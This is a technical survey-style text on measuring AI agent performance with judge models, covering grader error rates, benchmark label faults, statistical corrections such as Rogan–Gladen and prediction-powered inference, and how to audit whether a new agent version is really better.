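Judge models make both kinds of error. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* also found unstable verdicts on LiveMCPBench, where one model call writes new grading criteria and another applies them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same answers 50 times, and 45% of the variation in scores was random noise. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found much steadier judges, with 73% of repeated gradings identical. A small change in a numerical score may not turn a pass into a fail.

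A judge that gives consistent verdicts can still make the same mistakes repeatedly. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge made 85 errors on a set of 130 checklist items, and 25 of those errors were on five items. If the errors had been spread evenly, those five would have had about three. These three studies graded answers rather than long agent runs, so their figures are only a rough guide to how a judge will perform on such runs.

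Teams can measure the random part of grader error by having the judge grade the same saved transcripts several times. Any change in the verdict comes from the judge, because the transcript is the same. A person then has to look for the errors the judge makes every time. When pass^k is the main measure, it makes sense to start with tasks where the agent was marked as failing only one or two trials, since a single wrong verdict there can turn a consistent success into a failure.

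### The ceiling on a benchmark

If the tests for a share $b$ of the tasks reject all correct work, even a perfect agent can score only $1-b$. OpenAI's audit implied a ceiling of about 84% for SWE-bench Verified. An agent can exceed such a ceiling if it passes faulty tests by remembering the original solutions or by lucky guesses. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that the ten best agents on that benchmark have together solved 91% of its tasks. If OpenAI's count is right, those agents must between them have passed many of the tasks it considered faulty.

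Differences between agents are hard to interpret when their scores are near a benchmark's ceiling. The good agents have all solved most of the valid tasks, so their ranking depends increasingly on a few hard tasks, on chance and on which agent happens to satisfy the faulty tests.

The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified were within 3.6 points of each other in September 2026, and the largest gap between neighbours was 1.4 points. With 500 tasks, Dong, Zhan and Hu's test can reliably detect a difference of about 6.3 points. None of the 45 pairs among the ten agents differed significantly.

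Test errors are also larger than the gaps between neighbouring agents in the ranking. The strengthened tests from *SWE-ABS* reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, but the share ranges from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. Dong, Zhan and Hu applied these corrections to the top 30 agents, where neighbours are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Of the 18 neighbouring pairs that weren't tied, eight swapped places. Deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random swapped about as many pairs, which suggests that the original order of neighbours was mostly noise.

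The correction did reveal larger differences between agents. Before the correction, 23 of the 30 agents were statistically tied with the leader, and afterwards only five remained at the top. Better grading can therefore separate groups of agents even when it can't distinguish seventh place from eighth. Dong, Zhan and Hu recommend publishing such groups instead of exact ranks.

Repairing faulty tasks removes the ceiling they put on scores, but sampling error remains. On Nadgir and colleagues' corrected version of CORE-Bench, one agent solved all 39 tasks and several others solved 38. Each task counts for 2.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the perfect score extends down to 91%. With the same type of interval, an agent would have to complete about 380 tasks without a failure to show that its success rate is above 99%. All 380 would need to be sound, because a single faulty task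 could cause a failure.

### Label errors that hide real failures

When the best models score around 95% on a benchmark, researchers often assume the remaining errors are faults in the answer key and move on to a harder benchmark. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption on samples from 15 older language model benchmarks, mostly short questions in mathematics, logic and reading.

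A **platinum benchmark** is one clean enough that a reliable model should score 100%. To build one, researchers gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. This procedure misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the key, so some faults probably remain.

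Vendrow and colleagues removed 27 of the 300 questions in SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, and corrected the answers to three others. The average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so more than three quarters of the apparent failures had come from the benchmark. On most of the benchmarks they checked, faulty questions or answers caused more than half of the models' recorded errors.

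The other errors were real, and some were basic. All 24 models got at least one question wrong on the cleaned version of GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. Most models misread a sentence about someone stirring coffee with a pen, and got wrong whether the pen or the coffee ended up full of ink. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to round up after an exact division, and did so in 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

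These models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would presumably do better, but the measurement problem remains. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that fails 1% of the time and one that never fails both score around 95%, and their developers can blame the key for all of the errors. At an airline that handles a million requests a year, the first model would fail 10,000 times.

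The closest successor for agents is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). An earlier review had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, so the study tested 15 models on the other 26, with five runs per task. Accuracy was significantly higher on these clean tasks than on the full set. The agents' stated confidence also matched their results better, because a faulty answer key makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident. But consistency did not reliably improve, and it was only modest even for the newest models. As in the platinum study, removing the faulty tasks exposed unreliability in the models themselves.

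Part of the reason may be how they measure consistency. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs of task $t$ that pass, the task's consistency score is $(2\hat p_t-1)^2$. A task scores 1 if it passes every time or fails every time. A broken task that always fails therefore counts as perfectly consistent, and removing it can lower the average. The same removal would raise pass^k, so the same faults can shift published consistency results in opposite directions, depending on the measure used.

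Other groups are also cleaning up agent benchmarks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which presents an automated auditor, cites ELT-Bench-Verified, where a language model looks for the causes of failures on data engineering tasks and people check its findings. But *J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that the revised τ-bench still contains unsolvable tasks and tasks without a unique correct end state.

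### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a team knows its grader's error rates, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q-\text{FPR}}{J}$$

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for judge models, and it works for any grader that gives pass-or-fail verdicts.

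Suppose a judge passes 366 of an agent's 1,000 trials. To estimate the judge's error rates, people label another 200 randomly chosen trials of the same agent, and the judge grades those too.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People say success** (40) | 38 | 2 |
| **People say failure** (160) | 35 | 125 |

The grader's estimated true positive rate is 38/40, or 95%, and its estimated false positive rate is 35/160, or 21.9%, so J, the difference between them, is 0.731. Correcting the measured success rate of 36.6% for these errors gives (0.366 − 0.219)/0.731, or 20.1%.

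This estimate is much less certain than the raw score seems to be, because the error rates come from a small sample. With $n$ graded trials, $m_0$ labelled failures and $m_1$ labelled successes, its variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+(1-p)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}+p^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}\right]$$

Here the 95% interval is 20.1% plus or minus 8.3 points, or about 12% to 28%. Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples widen it slightly, to between 11% and 29%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false acceptance rate, so even grading an unlimited number of trials would only reduce the margin to about 7 points.

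The uncorrected interval, 34% to 40%, looks far more precise than the corrected one but excludes the likely true value. In Lee and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 graded responses, the corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except near the crossover where the errors cancel.

### When the correction fails

Dividing by J magnifies every error in the numerator. If J is 0.1, a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. When J is 0, the verdicts contain no information about success, so no formula can recover the true success rate from them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore states the correction on the condition that TPR is higher than FPR.

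*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example with real data, in which Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Its J was 0.38 on answers from one model and only 0.09 on answers from another, Gemma 3. The corrected interval for Gemma 3's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%, because the judge's verdicts barely distinguished that model's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

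The formula can also give impossible answers. If the judge in the earlier example had passed only 18% of the trials, which is less than its estimated false acceptance rate, the corrected success rate would be −5%. Software usually replaces a negative result with 0. Before accepting the 0, a team should check whether sampling error could explain the negative result or whether the error rates don't apply to these trials, perhaps because the tasks differ from those used to estimate the rates. An estimate above 100% can have the same causes.

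Even when the correction works, it may be a poor use of the labels. In the example, people found 40 successes in 200 random trials. That alone gives an estimate of 20% plus or minus 5.5 points, a smaller margin of error than the corrected estimate's 8.3 points. The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to estimate the agent's success rate directly.

Lee and colleagues calculated when the correction beats using the same number of labels directly. A judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures must be right at least 85% of the time. A judge that is right 90% of the time helps if the agent's true success rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

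### Prediction-powered inference

A method from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) combines the judge's verdicts with the direct evidence in the labels:

1. The judge grades a large number of trials. In the example, it passes 36.6% of 1,000.
2. People label a random sample of further trials, and the judge grades these as well. People pass 20% of the 200, and the judge passes 73 of them, or 36.5%.
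3. The team subtracts the judge's rate on the sample from the human rate. The difference, called the **rectifier**, is −16.5 points.
4. It adds the rectifier to the judge's rate on the large set, which gives 20.1%.
5. It calculates an interval that includes the uncertainty from both sets of trials.

The basic method corrects the bias, but a mediocre judge can add more noise than information. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a tuned version, which starts from the human rate and adds only part of the judge's evidence:

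$$\hat p = \bar y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\hat q_{\text{large}}-\hat q_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar y_{\text{labelled}}$ is the success rate from the human labels, and the two $\hat q$ terms are the judge's pass rates on the large set and on the labelled sample. If the judge passes a larger share of trials in the large set than in the sample, the sample's success rate is probably a bit low, so the estimate moves up. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the labels. For a useless judge it is close to 0, and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In the example it is about 0.42.

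| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 36.6% | ±3.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 20.1% | ±8.3 points |
| Human labels alone | 20.0% | ±5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic | 20.1% | ±6.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 20.0% | ±4.6 points |

The tuned method does best, but the gain is modest. With it, 200 labels give an estimate about as precise as 290 labels would give alone. Li gives the upper limit on this increase as a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels. In the example $\rho$ is 0.61, so even with unlimited judge-graded trials, the 200 labels would be equivalent to only about 320. Doubling the effective number of labels would require a correlation of at least 0.71.

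The labelled trials must also resemble the ones the team wants to score. Suppose the team had collected equal numbers of successes and failures to study the judge's mistakes. With the same error rates, the rectifier would be only about −8.5 points, and basic prediction-powered inference would give 28% instead of 20%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 20% because it only requires the error rates to be the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

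Fiedler prefers the tuned prediction-powered method, with labels from the system under test, because it degrades more gradually when J is low. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also identifies conditions under which methods of this type have strictly smaller variance. The choice depends mostly on where the labels come from. A team that can label a random sample of its current agent's trials should probably use the tuned method. The Rogan–Gladen correction suits a team that already has a set of labelled trials, provided the judge's error rates are the same on the new trials.

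Whichever method a team uses, Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates and J with their intervals, and stating whether the score is raw or corrected and where the labels came from, so that anyone who later has better estimates of the error rates can redo the calculation. The intervals also need to allow for repeated trials of the same task, for example by resampling whole tasks instead of single trials. Labelling mistakes affect every corrected score, because the correction moves the score towards the labellers' verdicts.

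A corrected success rate doesn't give a corrected pass^k, because the same average grader error can leave pass^8 almost unchanged or cut it by a third. To correct pass^8, a team can apply prediction-powered inference to whole tasks. The judge's verdict is then whether the judge passed all eight trials of a task, and the human label is whether all eight really succeeded. A person has to read up to eight trials for each task they label, but can stop at the first real failure.

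## Can a fixed judge tell whether a new version of an agent is better?

A fixed judge model can usually detect when a new version of an agent is much better or much worse than the old one, but it is unreliable when the versions are close, which is when a team most needs help deciding.

Many teams run the old and new versions of an agent on the same tasks, score both with one judge and ship the version with the higher pass rate. They know the judge makes mistakes but assume it makes them equally often for both versions, and therefore that a change in judged success reflects a change in real success.

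### When the mistakes cancel out

A fixed judge can tell which version is better if it wrongly rejects successes and wrongly accepts failures at the same rates for both. Suppose it accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures. The difference between these shares, called Youden's J, is 0.7. If the agent's true success rate rises from 60% to 63%, its judged rate rises from 62% to 64.1%. The 3-point gain is multiplied by J and shrinks to 2.1 points, but with enough trials the better version should still score higher.

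If the error rates differ between versions, the judged difference has a second component. Li writes it as

$$\Delta_{\text{judged}}=\delta+J\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

where $J$ is the judge's value on the old version and $\delta$ is the part that comes from the change in error rates:

$$\delta=p_{\text{new}}\,(\text{TPR}_{\text{new}}-\text{TPR}_{\text{old}})+(1-p_{\text{new}})\,(\text{FPR}_{\text{new}}-\text{FPR}_{\text{old}})$$

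Here $p_{\text{new}}$ is the new version's true success rate, and TPR and FPR are the shares of successes and failures that the judge accepts. Suppose the new version solves tasks in a less familiar way, and the judge recognises fewer of its successes:

| | Old version | New version | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True success rate | 60% | 63% | +3 points |
| Successes the judge accepts | 90% | 83.7% | |
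| Failures the judge accepts | 20% | 20% | |
| Judged success rate | 62% | 60.1% | −1.9 points |
| Corrected with the old version's error rates | 60% | 57.3% | −2.7 points |

In this case $\delta$ is −4 points. The true gain of 3 points contributes 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points, so the judge's scores show a loss of 1.9 points. The sign flips whenever $\delta$ has the opposite sign to the true difference and is larger in magnitude than $J$ times that difference, so a small true difference is easy to reverse.

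The last row shows the result of the Rogan–Gladen correction, using error rates the team measured on the old version. Dividing by $J$ restores the true gain to its full 3 points, but it also enlarges $\delta$ from −4 points to −5.7. The correction would still help if the improvement were large. With a true gain of 30 points and a $\delta$ of −4, the measured gain would be 17 points and the corrected gain would be 24.3.

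A judge's overall error rates can differ between two versions of an agent even if it treats them identically on every task, because the versions may solve different tasks and some tasks are harder to judge. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, the new version solves 10 that the old one failed and fails 7 that the old one solved, a true gain of 3 points. If the judge's $J$ is 0.4 on the 10 tasks and 0.8 on the 7, the expected judged difference is (10 × 0.4 − 7 × 0.8)/100, a loss of 1.6 points.

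### Twenty updates to coding agents

Li measured these effects on 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all built on one small scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. Before collecting any judge verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of old and new versions. Most were model upgrades, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and others changed the scaffold or the reasoning effort. Three judges read each agent's patches for the same 250 issues and decided whether each patch fixed its issue. The benchmark's tests supplied the reference verdicts. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding partway through, so Li reports its results separately.

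The judges ranked the 35 agents fairly well overall, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 against the tests. They did worse on the 20 pairs:

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini | GPT-6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs with detectable version-dependent error | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Release decisions that differ from the tests' | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average error in the difference, uncorrected | 3.3 points | 2.9 points | 5.1 points |
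| Average error, corrected with the old version's rates | 20.3 points | 21.8 points | 16.5 points |

Of the 60 comparisons, 32 had a detectable version-dependent part. When Li simulated judges that treat all agents alike on any given task, only about 1% of comparisons met the same criterion, so chance and differences in which tasks the agents solve can't explain the result.

The version-dependent part of the error favoured the newer version by 6.8 points on average. Shrinkage took about 4 points off the judged gains, which still ended up 2.8 points too large. A team can't count on the two errors partly offsetting each other for any particular release.

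For each release decision, Li used a 95% interval to class the new version as better, worse or neither. In eight of the 11 disagreements between the judge and the tests, only the judge's results showed an improvement, and in the other three only the tests' results did. One update gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a newer scaffold and a high reasoning setting. Its success rate fell by 0.4 points on the tests, but rose by 8.0 points when GPT-5 mini was the judge and by 9.6 when GPT-6 Sol was, and both judges' intervals excluded zero. The tests' interval ran from −5.2 to +4.4 points, so a modest real gain is possible.

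The simulated judges disagreed with the tests in about a third of comparisons because shrinkage alone hides many real improvements, so eleven disagreements is not many. No judge confidently rated a real improvement as a decline. On these coding tasks, the main risk was that a team would ship an update it believed was better when the evidence didn't show an improvement.

### Why newer versions looked better than they were

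On the same issues, all three judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the 35 agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed patches from the weaker half. They also accepted more of the stronger agents' successful patches, but that increase was smaller, so the judges were worse at telling success from failure for the stronger agents.

Li later repeated the test with eight agents built on OpenHands. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and how often the judges accepted its failures averaged 0.94, compared with 0.82 for the original agents. The follow-up used the same 250 issues, so it extends the finding to another scaffold but not to other tasks.

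Perhaps strong agents write wrong patches that look more like right ones. The study doesn't establish this, and Li's randomised test had already found that the agents' closing messages made no detectable difference on average. Errors in the tests are another possible explanation. SWE-bench's tests reject some correct fixes, and if strong agents wrote more of those fixes, some of the apparent false acceptances would be correct verdicts.

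Li checked this by having GPT-5.5 review 489 patches with access to the human fix but not the test results. When most judges had accepted a patch that failed the tests, GPT-5.5 disputed the failure 23% of the time, about as often for weak agents as for strong ones. This makes the tests a less likely explanation. However, GPT-5.5 may share the judges' blind spots, and no person had reviewed the patches as of the study's latest revision. Li has also kept the code and individual verdicts private, so other researchers can't yet recheck the results.

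Judges trained specifically for grading can also become less accurate when the models they grade improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers to mathematics problems from older, weaker models, then tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Accuracy fell in all nine combinations of three base models and three training methods, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining on the newer models' answers helped every time, though in one case by only 0.3 points. These judges chose between two answers instead of grading an agent's run, so the effects may differ in size for agents.

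### Calibration carried over from the old version

Reusing a judge's error rates from an old version of an agent can make the evaluation of a new version less accurate. In Li's comparisons, it raised the average error from 3.8 points to 19.5 and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. Teams that have measured those rates with human labels may still want to reuse them, because labeling each new release's runs is expensive.

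The increase is so large because the correction divides by J, and the judges' median J on these pairs was only 0.19 to 0.38. Sampling error in the old labels would have caused some of the increase by itself. The same correction multiplied the average error by 1.7 for simulated judges that treat all agents alike, and by 5.2 for the real judges.

The correction did less harm elsewhere. On the coding runs that Claude Opus 5.5 could judge, it raised the judge's error from 3.5 points to 5.2. On AgentRewardBench, it raised the average error from 4.3 points to 6.7. The correction does less harm when the judge is good, but it made the average comparison worse on all three datasets Li studied.

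On Fiedler's biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points that made the wrong ranking look well supported. The correction assumed the judge was equally good on both models, although its J was far lower for Gemma.

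Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. A clear difference is a strong reason not to share calibration between models, but sharing can be unsafe even without one. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction confidently put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was really 0.3 points ahead. Two versions can also have the same J but different error rates. If the judge accepts 5 percentage points more of the new version's successes and 5 points more of its failures, J stays the same, but the judge scores the new version 5 points higher for the same performance.

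A judge's accuracy can also change with the subject matter. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), which deals with systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, found that even its strong judge varied in reliability between datasets. A release that adds a new kind of task may therefore need new labels even if the agent's style hasn't changed.

### The judge that preferred the worse agent

The clearest reversal in Li's study is on τ-bench's retail tasks. By the benchmark's own reward, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 71% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62%. The judge, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points, with an interval from 12 to 24. The agents use competing models rather than successive versions of one, but a team switching between them would face the same comparison.

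τ-bench's policy tells agents not to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this in every conversation, while GPT-4o did it in 43% of its successful retail conversations and much less often within each one. The habit doesn't change the final database, so the reward ignores it. But Li's prompt asked whether the agent had followed the policy, and GPT-6 Sol enforced the rule strictly.

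Across the retail and airline tasks, GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited this rule in about 111 of them (32%). It never cited the rule when rejecting GPT-4o's successful conversations. Restoring the nine-point gap would require changing about 116 verdicts in the retail tasks alone, so the rule seems to explain much of the reversal but probably not all of it.

A company that needs every rule followed might accept GPT-6 Sol's verdict, but one that cares whether the customer got the right refund would have shipped the worse agent by following that verdict, because of a harmless habit. Calibration can't show which standard is right, so the team has to choose one before it collects labels.

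The other three judges put Claude ahead in retail but overestimated its lead as 11 to 21 points. Requiring three of the four judges to accept a conversation reduced the error to half a point, because their biases were in opposite directions. On the coding tasks, the judges' biases were mostly in the same direction, and a majority vote of the three was still off by 4.3 points on average.

### Large gaps and small gaps

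Judges do much better when the agents differ widely in quality. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, studied a common kind of release gate, in which a language model plays the customer, a judge scores the conversations, and the agent with the higher average score passes. Across 25 agent configurations from six providers on τ²-bench, the gate's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the benchmark's reward.

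When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, the gate chose the agent with the lower reward less than 1% of the time. When the rates were closer, it did so in 27 of 87 pairs (31%), compared with 50% expected from choosing at random. The 95% interval for the 31% is wide, from 12% to 50%, because many pairs share the same underlying models.

Part of the 31% is probably noise in the reward. Each configuration had about 150 conversations, so the difference between two success rates has a standard error of 5 or 6 points if the conversations are independent. In a pair 3 points apart, the agent with the lower measured reward could easily be the better one, so the gate may sometimes have been right. Even so, with that many conversations, neither the gate nor the reward could reliably show which agent in such a pair to release.

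Bodhwani and colleagues tried several repairs. Averaging four judges left the error rate unchanged at 27 of 87. Reweighting the simulated customers to match human ratings helped on the data used to fit the weights, but not on customer types left out of the fitting. Declining to choose when the gate's scores differed by less than their sampling noise cut the error rate to 15% on the remaining pairs. They recommend periodically checking the gate against a verifiable reward to measure the smallest gap it can resolve, and repeating the check whenever the judge, the simulated customer or the set of candidate agents changes.

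Their study also found that Claude Opus 4.8, when used as a judge, was biased toward Claude agents compared with GPT-5.5. It scored them 0.75 points higher relative to other agents, on a seven-point scale, than GPT-5.5 did. This bias did not change the broad ranking, but it could easily decide a close comparison between a Claude agent and a rival, which matters when a team changes providers.

A judge that usually agrees with people can still make any of these errors. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that a judge with 90% agreement can overstate one model's success rate by 10 points and understate another's by 10. So 90% agreement guarantees the right order only if the models' true success rates are more than 20 points apart. For a gap of 2 points, the judge would need to agree more than 99% of the time on each model. This is the worst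 case, and real judges usually do better.

They also show how a ranking can be completely reversed. Suppose a weak model writes the answer key for a set of yes-or-no questions, and every model under test gets right everything that the weak model gets right. Whenever a better model correctly answers a question that the weak model got wrong, its answer contradicts the key and counts as a mistake, so the best model comes last. The bias in this example runs against stronger models, whereas Li's coding judges favoured stronger agents, so a team can't assume which way a judge's bias runs without checking.

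### Checking the judge on old outputs

A judge with a fixed name isn't always a fixed judge, because the provider can update the model without notice. One safeguard is to keep a frozen set of outputs with human labels and have the judge score them again at regular intervals. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, developed a version of this for products under continuous monitoring. (This is a different Li from the one who compared the coding agents.)

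The method works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of outputs, and the team records the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ones.
2. During monitoring, the current judge rescores a random item from this set at regular intervals.
3. A running statistic accumulates evidence that the gap has moved up or down. It keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often the team looks at it.
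4. If only the product's own scores have dropped, the method blames the product. If the gap on the frozen set has also moved, before the product alarm or soon after it, the method blames the judge.

The third step matters because repeated checks with an ordinary test produce many false alarms. In the experiments, a standard rolling test raised an alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. The new method detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs. When a stricter scoring prompt lowered the product's scores, the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

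Only a change in the judge can change the results on the frozen set, so an alarm is easy to interpret. But the set contains no outputs from the new version. In the example with the 3-point gain, the judge would still accept 90% of the successes in the frozen set but only 83.7% of the new version's. The check would not detect this difference, and the release decision would be wrong.

The check is still worth keeping, particularly when a team compares today's score with last month's. In Li's coding study, the same three judges repeated 86% to 91% of their verdicts when they scored 100 of the patches again. Scoring both versions in the same period, with their runs in random order, keeps a change in the judge from affecting only one of them.

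### A paired audit of the new version

Li recommends using the judge to decide which comparisons need a closer look, and basing the decision itself on labelled runs from both versions:

1. The team decides what counts as success, including whether a harmless breach of policy is a failure.
2. It runs both versions on the same pool of tasks, and the judge scores every run.
3. It draws a random sample of tasks from the pool. People or reliable tests then establish the true outcome of both versions on each sampled task. If people do this, it is sensible to hide which version produced which run.
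4. Each sampled task gets a score of +1 if only the new version succeeded, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. The average is a direct estimate of the true difference.
5. The team adjusts this average with the judge's verdicts on the whole pool, using the tuned form of prediction-powered inference.
6. It calculates an interval and makes the decision from that. It also publishes the judge's error rates for each version.

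The fifth step applies the formula for a single success rate to the difference between the versions:

$$\hat\Delta=\bar D_{\text{sample}}+\lambda\,(\bar Z_{\text{pool}}-\bar Z_{\text{sample}})$$

where $\bar D$ is the average true difference, $\bar Z$ is the average difference according to the judge, and $\lambda$ is the tuned weight. The judge can favour one version without biasing the result, since the same bias appears in both of the $\bar Z$ terms and cancels on average.

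Suppose a team has 300 tasks and labels 80 of them. On those 80, the new version passes 12 tasks that the old one failed and fails 8 that the old one passed, a difference of +5 points. The judge's scores show a difference of +10 points on the same 80 tasks and +7 on the whole pool, so the sample probably favored the new version slightly. With a weight of 0.2 on the judge's correction, the estimate becomes 5 + 0.2 × (7 − 10), or 4.4 points. The 95% margin is about 9 points either way, so the team can't tell from this audit whether the new version is better.

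A larger audit would take a lot of reading. If the two versions differ on a quarter of the tasks and the true gap is 5 points, Li's formula gives about 217 labelled tasks out of 300 for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Each task needs two verdicts, one per version, so the team would have to read 434 runs, which takes about 72 hours at ten minutes each. It might as well label the whole pool. To show that the new version would also be better on future tasks of the same kind, the team would need about 780 tasks, more than the pool contains.

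The judge only slightly reduces the number of tasks that need labels. In Li's simulated audits of 80 coding tasks, the interval was 14.9 points wide with labels alone and 14.2 with the tuned method, about 5% narrower. With the untuned method it was 19.8 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge. On AgentRewardBench, the tuned method narrowed the interval by 13%. With a judge as informative as those on AgentRewardBench, the 217 tasks in the example would fall to 202. With the typical coding judge, the same formula gives about 214.

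A judge saves few labels here because two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Only the tasks where their outcomes differ show which is better, and judges seem to be less accurate on those. On AgentRewardBench, J was 0.55 on tasks where the two agents' outcomes differed and 0.67 on the rest. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that if the judge is no better at the task than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. Li's coding judges saved far fewer than that. Even with unlimited verdicts from them, 80 labelled tasks would have been only as informative as about 87 without the judges.

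Using the same tasks for both versions saves far more labels. If each version succeeds on about 60% of tasks and their outcomes differ on a quarter of them, separate random samples would need nearly twice as many labels for the same precision. Intervals from very small audits are less reliable because the weight $\lambda$ is itself an estimate. With 20 tasks, Li's nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 90% of the time, and Li suggests 40 tasks as a rough minimum.
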